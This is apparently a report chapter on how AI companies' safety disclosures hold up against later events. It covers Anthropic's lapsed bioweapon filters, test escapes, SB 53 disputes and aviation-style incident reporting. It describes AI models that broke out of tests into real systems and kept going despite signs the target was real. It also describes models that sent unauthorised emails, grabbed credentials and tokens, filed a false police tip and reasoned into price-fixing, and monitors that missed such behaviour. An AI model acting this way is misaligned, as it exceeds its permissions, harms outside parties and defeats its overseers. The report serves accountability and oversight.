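The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", but such pressure may have limits. Five of the largest developers scored between 31 and 46 on the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. If so, published scores are more likely to improve the worst disclosures than to produce excellent ones.

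## Checking disclosures against later events and consequences

An audit score and the documents behind it describe a company at one moment. Months later, a safeguard may turn out to have been switched off, or a model may do something its tests did not predict. A reader can then return to the old document and check what the company had claimed, how long it took to notice the problem, where it corrected the claim, and whether anyone could hold it accountable.

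A bad outcome doesn't prove that a document was wrong. A company that put the chance of an incident at 5 percent and then had one may have estimated well, and a careless company may have avoided incidents by luck. It is fairer to compare the document with what the company knew, or could have found out, when it published. This requires knowing the publication date and when the relevant information became available.

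### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block dangerous answers about biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these classifiers did not run until April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had to search the raw transcripts to find anything.

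| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic deploys the filters, but not on its feedback platforms |
| February 2026 | Its first risk report rates the risk "very low" while the gap is still open |
| April 2026 | The gap ends |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic discloses the gap and changes the February rating to "low" |

Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Testing the filters more rigorously would not have revealed this omission, because the filters could have worked perfectly wherever they ran. The share of attempts that filters check matters as much as how well they block them. In a hypothetical case where filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts they check, one gets through. If 1 percent of attempts come through a channel with no filters, about two in every 100 get through, which doubles the risk.

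Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

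That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. If none of the 30 was harmful, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been, at 95 percent confidence. Red-teaming was also the obvious cover for misuse. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. The search's reliability also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

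Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still lowered its confidence, because finding one such gap made it more likely that others existed. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern, and also points out how long such mistakes last and how widely they spread before anyone notices.

The correction is fairly good. It gives the old rating, the new one and the reason, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places it in the category of known, rather than novel, weapons. But the correction appeared about four months after the gap had closed, and anyone who relied on the February rating in the meantime had no way of knowing it was out of date.

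Some claims need correcting more than once. Anthropic tries not to let a model's written reasoning affect its rewards in training, because that could teach the model to hide its thoughts from monitors. Anthropic admits in its August report that it had believed it had removed almost all leaks of reasoning into the reward process, then found more. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimates that the leaks affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. After a second correction of this kind, readers should treat the newest figure as a minimum.

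### Models that left their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment it published in September supply most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters real outside systems during a test |
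| From April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model do so in other tests |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and starts contacting the three organisations affected |
| 30 July | It publishes an account |
| August | It finds transcripts that the first search had missed, including the January incident |
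| 9 September | It discloses the fourth incident and withdraws its first explanation |

Anthropic published the three incidents six days after finding them. Noticing them took far longer, about three months for the earliest and about seven for the one in January. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Anthropic had spent months improving its monitoring and security, but it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". As with the filters, the failure occurred where the company hadn't been checking.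 Readers of any claim about monitoring should therefore ask which activities the monitoring leaves out.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Capability ratings are a limited guide to this sort of event. Anthropic reported that Claude had exploited no complex vulnerabilities in the three incidents the company described in July, so a model could cause such an incident while staying below every threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

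#### The explanation that didn't last

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and they apparently mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

Researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely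 on what Claude said it believed".

The July post warned that it reflected Anthropic's understanding at the time, and the company attributes the mistake partly to its wish to publish quickly. That speed seems reasonable, since the affected organisations needed to know. But the facts in the post proved more reliable than the explanation, and a company in a hurry could publish the facts and hold back the explanation.

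Corrections are also easy to miss. The July post has a note dated 3 August that corrects the name of an evaluation, but it has no note about the explanation Anthropic withdrew in September. Corrections are easier to find in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days after publishing it, Anthropic added a dated list of changes at the front. One change clarified that red-teaming had covered only one key component of a monitoring system.

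By September, Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which did not rule out milder ones. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one case from July, a model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

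#### What the earlier documents had said

Anthropic's earlier reports did describe this kind of behaviour. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the February report on Opus 4.6, which said the model had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens. Anthropic had also seen Mythos Preview search for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 talk itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

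Those reports did not show how severe the misalignment was. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this serious, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

The Opus 4.6 case is the most awkward because the January incident happened in the kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. Anthropic already had the evidence in its transcripts when it rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" in February. METR agreed with that rating in March, and wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR was right about public use, but neither organisation knew about the January incident.

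The incidents also weaken one of the arguments in the August risk report, which relied on Anthropic detecting a misaligned model's attempts to do harm. In September, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also classified the target as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

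### What insiders add

Outsiders learned of these failures when the companies chose to disclose them, but employees may know sooner. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson's job put him in an unusually good position to know how the reports were written. He could know what a draft said before executives saw it, who asked for changes, and how much time the staff had. But calling the culture broken is a judgement about the organisation, and it doesn't identify a false statement in any system card. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle much either, since a company can strengthen its controls and still have a bad culture. A useful follow-up would be to ask which report and claim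 are at issue and what the earlier draft said, and then to look for that draft.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

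"Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. The people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, or just less afraid of losing their jobs, and they may know about only one part of a model's testing. Readers can't question an anonymous source or see the test results. Still, the account is good evidence of serious disagreement, which is usually hard to see in a system card written as "we". Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The announcement fits the account but doesn't confirm the details about particular tests.

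Companies sometimes publish signs of their own internal disagreements. According to The Next Web, the review that Claude wrote for the August risk report disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". Claude was a useful source here because it had access to internal messages.

California's SB 53 gives some insiders a safer route than going to the press, but it covers a narrow group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people eligible. The law's special protections are for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so someone who only writes up other people's assessments might not qualify.

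### Allegations, investigations and findings

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

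OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The tests measured it only by proxy, so this finding is open to question.

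The dispute is mostly about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. A company that finds its rule ambiguous can publish a dated clarification before a release. Explaining the intended meaning in the system card for the model in question looks much more like changing the rule to fit the result, even if the explanation is sincere. A prosecutor would also have to establish which document counted as OpenAI's legal framework in February, three months before the company published its Frontier Governance Framework.

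California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. No SB 53 penalty against any developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of compliance, because an investigation could be under way in private.

SB 53 probably didn't require a report on the test incidents, since no injuries have been disclosed and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California still has to work on.

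Congress has asked questions but has not compelled answers. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Amodei on 10 August and called the reply insufficient on 2 September. He asked, among other things, whether the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking it. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Casar also objected that outsiders could not test the company's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic partly addressed this objection in its September assessment by providing test results and releasing the Mythos 5 transcript.

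Casar's question about network traffic had a precedent. He notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated it. A disclosure that gives only the date "we" discovered a problem can hide such a delay.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has stronger powers. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

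To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company intended to mislead them. An old system card could therefore be important evidence, though a subpoena shows only that the agency wants to see the documents.

| Matter | Stage in early December 2026 | The company's position |
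|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 | Allegation by a watchdog group | OpenAI says it complied |
| Consumer protection | FTC investigation | Anthropic warns investors of costs and changes |
| Claude's actions on outside systems | Anthropic's own finding of misalignment, with an investigation by METR agreed in September | Anthropic accepts that its first explanation was too favourable |
| The gap in the filters | Anthropic's own finding | Anthropic accepts that its February rating was too low |

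METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

### Protecting candid reports

Anthropic made both findings in the table against itself. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about gaps in its own safeguards. If disclosing such gaps mainly brings subpoenas, a company's lawyers will sensibly advise it to look for them less and write less about them.

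Aviation has had this problem for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes identifying details and publishes what others can learn from. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for a violation it learns about from another source if the pilot reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident,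 and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule.

A separate FAA programme for airlines is probably the closer model for AI companies. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it stops the violation at once, reports it promptly and before the FAA learns of it, and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

Anthropic's July disclosure would do fairly well under rules like these, because the company published within a week of finding the incidents. The filter gap is harder to judge, because it ended in April and the public did not learn of it until August. Much would depend on whether Anthropic had told any authority sooner. OpenAI would get no protection in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because it has not reported a violation and denies that there was one.

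Some of the aviation model would transfer badly to AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Customers and the organisations whose systems a model entered also have a claim to know who was responsible. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but offers no leniency in return for them. A state could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and accurately, while keeping the full penalty for concealment and misleading statements. It would also need a body to receive the reports that companies trust and that has the expertise to warn other companies, as NASA does for pilots.
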